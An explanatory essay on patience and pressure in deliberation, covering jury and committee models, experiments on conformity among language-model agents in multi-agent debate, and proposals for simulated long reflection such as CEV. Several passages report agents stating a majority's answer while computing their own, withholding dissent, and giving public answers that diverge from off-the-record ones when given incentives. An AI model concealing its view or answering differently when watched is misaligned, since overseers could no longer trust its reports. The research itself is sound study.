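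### When a deadline helps

Limiting debate can be a mistake if jurors want the same thing, even if biased jurors become intransigent when delay does them little harm. Bognar, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Smith (2008), in an earlier paper with the same title, studied jurors who have no bias and differ only in what they noticed. For these jurors, the longest possible conversation is the most efficient, and reducing the harm from delay is wholly good. When the loss from each round is already small, cutting it to a thousandth lets them argue for about ten times as many rounds. The total loss from waiting and the expected loss from wrong verdicts both fall to about a hundredth.

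When unbiased jurors argue for a long time, the case is usually close, because clear evidence would have settled it early. Although the last rounds are spent on these close cases, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues report that any fixed cutoff leaves equally patient, unbiased jurors worse off. Each already stops when another round is no longer worth the delay, and because they share the same aims, that is also the best time for the other to stop.

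When jurors' aims conflict, they spend much of the waiting trying to get their own way. A deadline that forces an early agreement then generally improves matters, as does an understanding that one of them will give way immediately. But members of a real group may not know whether they disagree about aims or about the evidence, because people who want different things often believe that the others have misread the evidence.

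### Committees that learn while they wait

Lones and Moritz learn only from each other's refusals, whereas a committee that runs more tests or calls more referees gains new evidence during the delay. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Suen and colleagues, 2018) models a committee that receives new evidence for as long as it deliberates. Members can vote for either of two options or for carrying on, and the process stops when enough of them back one option. In this model, more patient members, more varied preferences and rules closer to unanimity all lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

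*Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010), one of two papers that the 2018 article combines, showed that if the burden of waiting is small enough, such a committee always ends up unanimous, whatever its voting rule. As long as members disagree about the decision, they agree that it is worth learning more, so in this model they reach unanimity through persuasion.

Lizzeri and Yariv cite a study of juries in Birmingham, England, when the law already allowed majority verdicts. Juries decided only 15 of 326 cases by a majority in 1975 and 1976. That fits the model, but Lizzeri and Yariv point out that jurors who have already lost may join the majority to avoid unpleasantness, since their votes no longer matter.

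Making delay less of a burden has opposite effects in the two models because evidence arrives differently. In the committee model, new evidence keeps arriving and everyone interprets it the same way, so enough of it will outweigh any member's leanings. A jury gets its evidence at the trial. Lizzeri and Yariv reply that jurors go on learning as they sift it, like students going over their lecture notes together. That is reasonable for the first day or two, but by the fourth day the jurors have probably gone over the evidence several times, and their situation is closer to that of Lones and Moritz.

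Under majority rule, a single impatient member can lead a committee to a hasty decision, according to *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), the other paper behind the 2018 article. Suppose three people are choosing between two computer systems and see new test results each week. One leans towards system A and another towards B, and both would like to see more tests. The third just wants to finish and will vote for almost anything. The member who prefers A fears that next week's results will favour B and that the impatient member will then help to adopt it, so it is safer to vote for A now, while the impatient member will agree. The member who prefers B reasons the same way. The committee may therefore decide almost at once, although two of its three members wanted to wait.

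Requiring more votes prevents this. In a committee of five that needs four votes, two members who lean the same way cannot win with only the impatient member's help. A single very patient member can prolong deliberation, but can keep it going without end only under unanimity. Chan and Suen's result suggests that a rule just short of unanimity protects a group against both very impatient and very patient members.

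### Waiting as a measure of how much people care

People can also disagree because they want different things, and then no evidence would settle the matter. An ordinary vote ignores how strongly they feel. If two members of a three-person hiring committee slightly prefer one candidate and the third has a very strong reason to prefer the other, the two win the vote. If all three have to agree, the two may give in because their slight preference isn't worth another afternoon of discussion.

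*Conclave* (Kwiek, 2014) analyses committees whose members vote repeatedly between two options and find each round a burden. Requiring more than a simple majority moves power from the member in the middle to members with stronger preferences. Some such rule is always better than simple majority if everyone's gains and losses count equally. The ideal share of votes required is higher when many members are nearly indifferent and a few care a great deal. Unanimity may still be a bad rule, though a rule close to it may be efficient.

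Kwiek and two colleagues first tested the idea on committees of three in 2016, and found that waiting produced better results than a majority vote when members differed in how much they cared. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos ran a larger version in *Voting as a War of Attrition* (2019). In every committee, two people preferred one option and one preferred the other. The computer privately told each person how many points, from 1 to 60, they would get if their side won. Most values were low, with a median of 6 and a mean of 12.8. Each person then lost points as a clock ran, until they pressed a button to stop opposing the other option. The first side whose members had all pressed the button lost.

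In theory, those who care more wait longer, so waiting should pick the better option nearly every time when nobody can see who is still holding out. The researchers calculated what a committee could expect to earn in total:

| Method | Points from the chosen option | Points after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Waiting, without feedback | 30.0 | 22.1 |
| Always choosing the better option | 30.2 | not applicable |

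Waiting achieves almost all the available improvement in the choice, a gain of about four points, but the delay itself loses nearly eight. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the decision affects. Kwiek and colleagues argue that a few uncomfortable days for cardinals or jurors matter little beside the quality of a decision that affects many others. In a housing co-operative, nearly everyone affected is at the meeting, and the waiting would cancel out the gain.

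In the laboratory, three-member committees chose better when they decided by waiting each other out than by majority vote. They chose worse and waited longer when members could see who was still holding out. Letting all three talk beforehand saved time but led to worse choices. When only the two allies could talk to each other, the committee chose better but saved little time, if any. The lone member did better in these waiting contests than under majority rule, partly because one of the two allies tended to drop out early and leave the other to hold out alone.

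However, people may not need to suffer to show what they care about. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) let participants talk before voting under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. When participants could not talk, the three rules produced clearly different results. Talking reduced these differences and improved the groups' decisions under every rule, although holding out required no sacrifice. Talk is probably less reliable when people have strong reasons to exaggerate, and signals that require sacrifice are most useful then.

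### The price of an hour

How long a member holds out indicates conviction or concern only if an hour of delay is about equally burdensome for everyone. Suppose a member values winning at *V* and loses *c* for each hour of delay. Dividing both by *c* leaves the choice of when to quit unchanged, so *V* and *c* affect that choice only through their ratio, *V*/*c*. Someone who values winning at £30 and loses £3 an hour will quit at the same moment as someone who values it at £10 and loses £1 an hour. The others see only when each person quits, so they cannot tell who cared more.

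The economists themselves rely on this equivalence. Chan and Suen suggest reading their impatient members as people with little at stake. Lizzeri and Yariv treat a disagreement about the importance of a decision as equivalent to one about the cost of gathering evidence. This is convenient in a model, but on a real jury it hides the difference between jurors who care little about the verdict and jurors who find it hard to keep holding out. Johnny Galvan, who needed to find work, gave up his vote against a death sentence. By this measure, he would appear to care little whether the defendant lived.

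When the cost of holding out varies by chance, holding out is only weaker evidence of how much each side cares. If one side cares twice as much as the other, and each side's hourly cost is equally likely to be £1 or £4, the side that cares more loses only when its cost is £4 and the other's is £1, which happens one time in four. Costs that correlate with opinions are a worse problem, because the errors then all favour the same side. At the biodiversity conference in Cali, the poorer governments tended to want the new fund and could least afford to miss their flights, so how long they held out was bound to understate how much they wanted it.

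Lost wages are only part of the burden of continuing to deliberate. A poor juror may lose fewer pounds per day than a well-paid one and still be hurt more, because the money was for rent. Another hour is harder on a tired person than on a rested one, and harder on a lone holdout than on any member of the majority. Someone who likes arguing may not find it a burden at all.

If everyone knew how hard it was for each person to stay another hour, they could treat a long refusal from a busy parent as stronger evidence than the same refusal from someone with nothing else to do. But patience would still be an advantage. Lones and Moritz know how much delay burdens each other, and patience still affects their verdicts in the same direction as bias. If Lones becomes more patient and Moritz is intransigent, wrongful convictions become more serious, even though Lones has learned nothing new about the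 case. Understanding why Lones can stay longer doesn't make the next hour any easier for Moritz.

Kwiek and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions would change if one side were known to be more impatient. In their experiments, everyone lost points at the same rate as time passed, so the results support waiting only when delay hurts everyone equally.

A refusal can also take so little effort that it carries little information. Fu and Howell (2023) found that when the US Senate strengthened the filibuster, senators made fewer speeches or spent less time on legislation, although the rule's defenders say it protects debate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Senate's Cloture Cop-Out* (2026) urges Republican leaders to force opponents of an election bill to hold the floor, so that blocking it takes effort again. That would make obstruction more informative only if the effort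 fell mainly on the obstructors. When Lyndon Johnson tried this with another bill in 1960, its supporters lost more sleep than the senators blocking it.

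## Pressure and persistence among language-model agents

Lost sleep and lost wages make a long refusal hard to interpret, so it would help to watch a deliberation in which nobody can lose either. Deliberations among language models come close. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Copies of one can argue for as many rounds as someone will pay for, without getting hungry or losing wages, so if they still give way to one another, exhaustion cannot be the reason.

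Researchers usually study pressure and persistence among language-model agents with multi-agent debate, a method that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 to make models' answers more accurate. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every agent reads the others' latest answers and reasons, usually along with its own previous answer, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority's answer becomes the group's answer. Saying that an agent "gives in" means only that its written answer changes to match the others'.

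### Three peers with the same wrong answer

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, adapted Asch's experiment for language models, using facts that take two steps to work out. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", an agent has to get from the church to Spain, which the text never mentions, and then to Madrid. The agent first completed the sentence alone, and the test continued only if it was right. It then read answers that the researchers had written for three other agents, all giving the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and completed the sentence again.

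How many gave in depended heavily on the model. All four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, and each was tested on between 476 and 668 questions. Ni and Zou also ran a version that replaced the agent's first answer with the words "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Original step still readable, own answer visible | Original step still readable, own answer hidden |
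|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

The last two columns are measured from the models' internal computations and cover only agents that gave in. A language model computes in layers, and a tool called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers in a layer into a ranking of the words the model is closest to producing. Ni and Zou measured how often the unspoken step, Spain in the example, was among the top 100 words when the agent began its second answer, and subtracted how often an unrelated place was. In Qwen3.5-4B, agents that gave the majority's answer still had the original step in the top 100 far more often than the unrelated place. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters.

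This looks like public compliance without private acceptance, but the reading shows only that the model computed the step, not that it believed anything. The threshold of 100 words is generous. With a threshold of ten, Qwen3.5-4B's figure falls to 12 points and the other three drop to zero. To test whether the step could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou pushed the model's internal state towards it. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with the larger Qwen model, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated place. Pushing towards the step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

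A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer whatever they believed, they nearly always obeyed, and the original step almost vanished from three of the four models. An agent following an order may never work out its own answer, so Llama's 3 points do not show that its peers persuaded it.

The most striking result is that Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when its own earlier answer was hidden, up from 8% when it was visible. It had seemed to be the firmest of the four models, but most of its firmness came from seeing that answer. Keeping a first opinion in view protects members of the averaging models in the same way. Llama, however, gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Its peers' messages also appeared where a user's normally go, which may have made it more likely to agree with them.

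At most 10% of agents gave in to a single peer, but five peers were not always more effective than three. Gemma gave in to three peers 25% of the time and to five only 8%. The two Qwen models and Llama rarely gave in when the peers named the right country but the wrong capital, so that part of the peers' claim matched what the agent had worked out. Three of the four models never gave in to a wrong answer on questions about capital cities, and yielded only on questions such as which country a person was born in.

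Ni and Zou tested later rounds on only one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Among the 49 agents that gave in every time, the reading of the original step fell from 86 points in the first round to 54 in the third. The premise was fading but still present, and three rounds are too few to show whether it would have disappeared.

All the questions were about countries, cities and universities and had known answers, and each model knew fewer than one in ten of the facts in the original collection. The peers repeated one sentence word for word and gave no reasons. The experiment is good evidence that these models can state a majority's answer while still computing the premise of their own answer. It is much weaker evidence about moral or political disagreement, where there may be no premise to look up.

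### Conformity and correction

Peers in a real debate are sometimes right, and debate is meant to help agents switch to right answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated such switches from conformity. The study gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and kept 1,040 on which the five disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: after only being asked to reconsider, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

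In the first condition, where agents reconsidered without peers, 37% of answers changed, with rates ranging from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Studies that count every change during a debate as conformity therefore include many changes that agents would make without peer influence. Among the answers that did not change on reconsideration, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw what its peers had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

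The majority's answer was right 77.35% of the time both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read one another's full reasoning, which took 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

Hao and colleagues also varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peers were right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. One right peer helped a little, but most of the improvement came when at least as many peers were right as wrong.

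Debate did much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, spies may do either, and the solver has to work out who is who. Three agents, usually different models of unequal ability, debated one character at a time. The groups solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% after. On eight-character puzzles, they solved 3% before and 36% after.

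Discussion among the agents may not explain the whole gain. A stronger model settled the characters on which the agents could not agree, and the study did not test agents reconsidering alone. But the tie-breaking cannot explain why individual agents improved nearly as much as the groups. An agent can check each step of an argument in a logic puzzle, so a correct argument is probably more persuasive there than in an exam question about law or history.

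Majorities still mattered. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer about 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini about 30%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. A lone dissenter with a good argument therefore had a fair chance of persuading the stronger models, but almost no chance with the weakest.

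Agents in a debate often seem to settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning for it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among answers that changed during debate, between 49% and 65%, depending on the model, already matched what the agent would later write. The range was 13% to 35% for agents reconsidering without peers. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a choice already made, much as jurors may find reasons for a vote after casting it. The peers' reasoning still had an effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its stated answer shifted the agent about twice as far as the answer without the reasoning.

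### More rounds

Batra and colleagues also extended some debates to twelve rounds and compared them with agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members never saw one another's answers. None of these agents could tire, so the near-total agreement came from the exchange itself.

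In the shorter, three-round debates, groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity ended on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In two of the three models, accuracy rose by about one percentage point over a simple vote before any discussion, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than when they reconsidered alone.

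Batra and colleagues measure what the agreement is worth by how strongly the agents' successes and failures go together. If the correlation is *ρ*, three agents carry as much weight as

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent voters. With no correlation that is three, and with perfect correlation it is one. After twelve rounds of debate the figure was between 1.02 and 1.07, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that had reconsidered alone were still worth between 1.70 and 2.10. Eleven agreeing jurors call for the same kind of discount.

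Other experiments that varied the length of discussion had similar results. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), three agents discussed multi-step reasoning questions for one to ten rounds before voting, and accuracy fell as the rounds increased. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from extra rounds and a slight decline on mathematics problems, though adding agents generally helped. In a small pilot on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy and unanimity both rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues found no significant change when agents went through a puzzle twice instead of once.

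So a few rounds sometimes help, and later rounds mostly add agreement. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) comes closest to showing an agent being worn down. Agents that had kept a correct answer through the first round resisted less after the second. Repetition may not be what weakened them, though. In the same experiments, agents were more likely to abandon a correct answer when fewer others shared it, and a holdout has fewer allies by the second round if some of them switched in the first. Asch's participants also gave way when their partner deserted them.

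Long exchanges can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to pressure. When Ni and Zou repeated every round word for word, agents began answering "correct" or "identical" instead of completing the sentence. In free debates among copies of Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell from 78% in the first round to 30% in the next. Of the 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer no peer had given, and only two adopted a peer's. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop. Language models do not tire, but some evidently lose track of the task. An experimenter who looked only at the change in accuracy could mistake this for persuasion.

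### Dissent that stays private

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a model of when talk rescues a group from a wrong majority. Let *c* be the chance that an agent facing a majority it disagrees with states the majority's answer instead of its own. Let *a* be the chance that such an agent also gives the majority's answer in private. Agents that do speak up make others reconsider and may reconsider themselves, and *γ* is the net gain in right answers from this. While only a few agents are right, their number multiplies each round by roughly

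1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The first subtracted term counts the agents who give up the right answer for the majority's, and the last term counts those who adopt the right answer because somebody spoke. The right answer spreads if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*) and dies out if *c* is above it.

When *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 27% a round at first if agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% a round, and less than a sixth of it is left after ten rounds. When *a* is zero, the threshold is 1, so a group whose members comply in public but keep their own view in private can still recover as long as some of them voice their dissent.

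To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues gave each agent some of the clues to a problem. In every round, they asked it one question to answer to the group and another whose answer they said nobody would see. They ran nine models on four sets of tasks. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. On three of the four sets, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above the threshold, while the fourth set showed no clear pattern.

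Models that reason at length before answering often stated their dissent, but they also adopted the majority's answer in private more often than other models and gained less from discussion. Switching their reasoning off increased the gain. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents always to go along in public, the gain nearly vanished. When they forced agents always to speak up, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answer in private as in public. The problem for those three was private acceptance, which a secret ballot would not have revealed.

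Mansuri and colleagues do not treat the private answers as beliefs, because an agent may be responding to how a question is framed. They also asked both questions on the same input, so the figures cannot show that stating an answer led an agent to adopt it.

A long conversation does not seem to be enough to make agents' public answers differ from their private ones. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared agents' public answers with answers given off the record. The two did not diverge over many turns of ordinary discussion. When the set-up gave one agent personal or professional reasons to agree with the other, its public answers moved away from its private ones, often almost completely.

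### One side that never moves

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested how committed participants affect a group. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2 discussed a policy question for ten rounds. In each round, they placed themselves on a scale from −2 to +2 and read everyone's reasons. Most started near the middle and could move one step a round. Up to ten others stayed at +2 whatever anyone wrote, though they produced fresh arguments every round. The table shows how far the remaining agents moved on average and how far an averaging model predicted they would move.

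| Agents fixed at +2 | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration | Climate change | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

On three of the topics, the agents' opinions drifted upwards even without stubborn members, so part of the shift reflects the language model's own leanings. AI regulation gives the clearest evidence of the stubborn agents' influence, because opinions on that topic hardly moved until they were added. The comparison with the averaging model is also less fair than it looks, because that model gave each person's first opinion half the weight in every round, while the language models saw only their latest opinion. *Silent Dissent* gives reason to expect this difference to matter a great deal.

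In Berjawi's study, fixed members made up a fifth of the group and moved nearly all the other agents close to their position in ten rounds. A similar share of committed confederates failed to shift the group in Centola's naming game, perhaps because participants met one partner at a time. Berjawi's agents read all the fixed members' arguments in every round and had no reason to stay with their group's habits.

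A persistent agent does not always win the others over. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) recreated the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. Ersoz gave each of twelve agents a character from the film, along with his biases, his arguments and, in most runs, his first vote. The lone dissenter raised doubts turn after turn, but 17 of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. GPT-4o agents changed about one vote per run. Llama-4-Scout agents changed two, or six when Ersoz told them not to cling to their first instinct. The only run to reach a verdict, an acquittal, was one in which agents chose their own first votes.

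Two models and three runs per condition are too few to show that the cause is the way companies train models to be safe and consistent, as Ersoz claims. A simpler explanation is that giving every agent a fixed character with a fixed list of arguments comes close to making all twelve of them committed participants, and two committed camps never agree in the averaging models either. The program also ended a run after three votes in a row without a change, so the effect of a much longer wait is untested.

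Agents in small groups can also hold their positions without any such script. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion, telling agents to seek common ground in some turns and to attack in others. At least 71% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with at most 19% under hostile ones. The final answer matched the initial one in 92% to 97% of cases. Most of the expressed agreement and disagreement was a matter of tone, though one model, Qwen3.8-27B, did become less sure of its earlier reasons. After a peer pushed back, it went from completely agreeing with those reasons to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, without changing its answer.

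These results fit together better if the number of agents on the opposing side is what matters. Qian's agents faced one or two peers, Ni and Zou's faced three who all agreed, and Berjawi's faced a bloc. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found the same effect in whole populations of one model. Each agent in turn saw what all the others thought and picked a side, with no memory of earlier rounds. When conformity was strong enough, a population that always settled on one view from an even split could get stuck on the other. The same pair of opinions did not produce this result with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

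An agent that refuses to change its answer is sometimes right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran three agents from different companies through two rounds of debate on 1,754 questions. On 39% of the questions the group was still split two to one at the end, and in about a quarter of those splits the lone agent had the right answer. They use 22 clues to guess when to trust the minority, including whether it kept its position throughout. Persistence is hard to interpret here because the prompts gave each agent a temperament, and one of those temperaments was to resist conformity.

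### Models and people

Only one of these studies, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), compared model groups with human ones. It used 500 recorded text chats in which about three people worked on a card puzzle that most people get wrong, and had groups of three model agents work on versions of the puzzle under similar rules. Agents could speak, change their answers and leave when they liked. In both kinds of group, discussion improved the average member's answer more often than it produced one better than the best member's first answer.

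Models followed majorities more readily than people did, settled earlier and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had picked. Human groups averaged 28 turns and model groups between 5 and 13, though the people had to stay for a minimum period. About 20% of the people who began with the right answer gave it up, compared with 12% to 79% of model agents, depending on the model. People who started out wrong were less likely to end up right than agents in most of the model groups, so people seem to have been harder to sway in both directions.

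Tak and colleagues also kept agents from leaving for the first 10 or 15 turns. With a minimum of 10 turns, the share of groups that ended below their best member's first score fell from 39% to 32%, but the share of cases in which agents followed a worse majority rose from 28% to 32%. Raising the minimum to 15 turns made little further difference. Longer discussion gave agents more time to raise good minority answers, but also to be won over by a bad majority.

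These results support one fairly firm conclusion about people, which is that pressure to agree does not depend on physical fatigue. Agents that have no body to tire still yield when they are outnumbered, when they are instructed to value cohesion and when their companions hold fixed positions. The percentages are not forecasts of human behavior, however, because the agents in most of these groups were copies of one model and shared its blind spots, as twelve jurors do not. Most were also small or old models, partly by design. Tak and colleagues found that groups of GPT-5 agents scored 98% on the puzzle, which left almost no failures to observe.

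Memory is a larger obstacle to simulating a person faithfully. An agent's only memory of a dispute is the text the experimenter leaves in its context, and hiding a single earlier answer made one model go from almost never giving in to almost always giving in. A person remembers their answer, why they gave it, who was watching and how it felt to give in the last time. The simulation would have to include those memories and the person's readiness to go along with a group, which varies a great deal between people. Nobody has tested whether a language-model agent matches a particular person in that readiness over a long dispute, and the longest debate in these experiments lasted twelve rounds.

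## What changes when nobody tires and time is unlimited

The longest debates in those experiments lasted twelve rounds. Some proposals for advanced AI depend on what people would think after years or centuries of reflection, which an AI would simulate or predict. Nobody in such a deliberation would have to sleep or go back to work, so the better arguments might win more often. But people outlast one another for many reasons, and a simulation removes only some of them.

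### A thinker with no deadline

The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out one such proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed it offered the first precise goal for an AI that would not obviously lead to terrible results if the AI pursued it without restrictions. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of working out what is valuable, instead of a list of values.

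Christiano's proposal starts from a mathematical description of one person's brain. He imagines giving that person a computer of unlimited power and all the time they want. The AI's goal is whatever values the person eventually settles on. The AI only has to reason about how this process would probably end, without running it, much as anyone can guess that it would not end in a wish for torture. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

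He presented the idea on the forum LessWrong as *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, and readers looked for ways the imagined thinker might fail. One compared the set-up to kidnapping someone and making them spend their life in a box working on a single moral question. The prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. The reader thought a simulated brain would feel the same, and doubted that anyone could simply remove the parts responsible for boredom and resentment.

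A simulation can easily leave out hunger, lost wages and the journey home. Weariness is harder to leave out, because an accurate model of a brain would get tired of an argument when the brain would. Someone has to decide to remove that weariness and judge how much of the person is lost with it.

Christiano replied that the thinker would probably start by creating a very pleasant environment and a community to work with, perhaps made of emulations (working computer copies) of themselves or of other people. Other readers worried that a person with complete control of pleasant surroundings might put off the question for ever, and that early choices about the surroundings could change their character. The thinker would also have to organise a society of copies and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own, which one reader thought was far too hard for one person.

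In a jury room, the majority also wants to go home, which limits how long it will press a holdout. A majority with no deadline can keep raising the subject indefinitely.

### What outlasts fatigue

Patience depends partly on temperament. Some people enjoy an argument, and others will concede almost anything to end one, whether or not the delay costs them money. In the war of attrition only relative impatience mattered, so making everybody more patient doesn't change who has the advantage.

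A small chance of giving in also adds up over a long deliberation. Suppose a lone dissenter has the same tiny chance of giving in each day, because of a bad mood or a wish for peace, and never changes back. The table shows the probability that they have given in after different lengths of time.

| Daily chance of giving in | After 1 year | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
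| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 17% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 31% |

A dissenter with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in each day would almost certainly hold out through a four-day jury deliberation, so the other jurors could not tell that dissenter from a committed participant, whose chance is zero. Over a thousand years, though, the dissenter would almost certainly give in.

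The table assumes that the daily chance of giving in stays constant. If people harden as they argue, as jurors seemed to in the simulations fitted to court records, a dissenter might hold out forever. People may also change back. If someone gives in with a daily chance *a* and returns to their old view with a daily chance *b*, then in the long run they spend a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of their time in dissent. With *a* at 1 in 10,000 and *b* at 1 in 1,000, that share is about 91%, and more time doesn't change it. More time does matter if the discussion stops on the first day that everyone agrees, because a longer discussion is more likely to reach such a day.

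The right to block becomes stronger when using it takes no effort, because the blocker no longer has to keep coming to meetings. Bargaining power then depends on what happens while there is no agreement and on who can best live with that.

A 2023 note by Yudkowsky on Arbital shows how much the fallback can matter. Bostrom had suggested settling disagreements between moral theories with an imaginary parliament whose delegates bargain, and in the original version a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. For the other 99%, the value of letting the bargaining fail is

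0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing at all. They would therefore do better to hand the 1% the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. No one in this example has to outlast anyone, and an extra thousand years of talk would not help the majority.

A simulation also makes it easy for a camp to gain influence by copying its members. In the averaging model, one camp wanted to spend nothing and another £100,000, and everyone else drifted to £75,000 because they gave the second camp three times the weight. If the first camp turns each member into nine and listeners weigh every voice as before, everyone else drifts to £25,000 instead, even though nobody has offered a new reason. CEV starts from people alive today and counts each of them once, so copies would not add votes, but they could still influence what other people think.

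As a remedy, a reader's comment on an online essay titled *CEV* proposed that the AI weigh each group by the information it has about itself, and divide the weight of any piece of information by the number of groups that share it. A perfect copy would then add nothing until its experiences began to differ. Because someone could get round this by making copies with slightly different goals, the reader added a separate rule to limit gains from growing numbers. The same reasoning applies to speaking turns, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster than others can prepare a thousand replies to each of theirs.

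Simulated people might also be able to edit their own minds so that they could never compromise. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the power to compromise. People do this with contracts and public promises, but they can usually escape those.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a sum of money, and each can irrevocably commit beforehand to accepting no less than three-quarters. If neither commits, they split it equally. If one commits, the other accepts a quarter. If both commit, they never agree and get nothing. Committing is the better choice only if the other person doesn't commit. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability one-half, so there is a one-quarter chance that they never agree.

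Some people would choose firm commitment without any thought of bargaining. A devout person, for example, may wish for a faith that never wavers. One of CEV's conditions is that people be "more the people we wished we were", which would turn this believer into a committed participant.

### Philosophers on endless discussion

People hoped that enough discussion would bring agreement long before anyone planned to simulate it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an "ideal speech situation" in which anyone may speak, anyone may question any claim, and people yield only to the better argument. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) examined the view of politics associated with this idea, in a version he admitted was stylised. In that view, public debate should change what people want, so that they end up unanimous and have no need to vote.

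Elster identifies two premises behind this. The first is that people cannot openly argue for a policy just because it suits them, so they have to talk about the common good. The second is that they cannot pretend for ever, and will come to hold the views they began by faking. He compares this to Pascal's wager, in which someone who acts as a believer for long enough becomes one.

The second premise describes a process that takes time, the same one by which a juror who votes against their own judgement later comes to believe the verdict. Elster warned against explaining the change by people's wish to bring their beliefs into line with their words, because preferences formed that way would not be their own. Supporters of the theory would have to show that reasoning caused the change.

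He also objected that people might never agree, even with unlimited time, because they could have legitimate and lasting differences about the common good. But he set this aside because real discussions always run out of time, often soonest when the issue is most important. "One can discuss only for so long", he wrote, and then the group has to decide, usually by voting. A simulated deliberation removes the time limit, so the objection about lasting differences becomes the important one.

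Another of Elster's objections applies even when time is unlimited. Unanimity may come from conformity, so he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. He meant that people's real preferences may change when they see which way the majority is going, and he assumed a secret ballot would protect those who only hide their views. A majority might consist entirely of conformists, each of whom would have dissented if there had been a minority to join.

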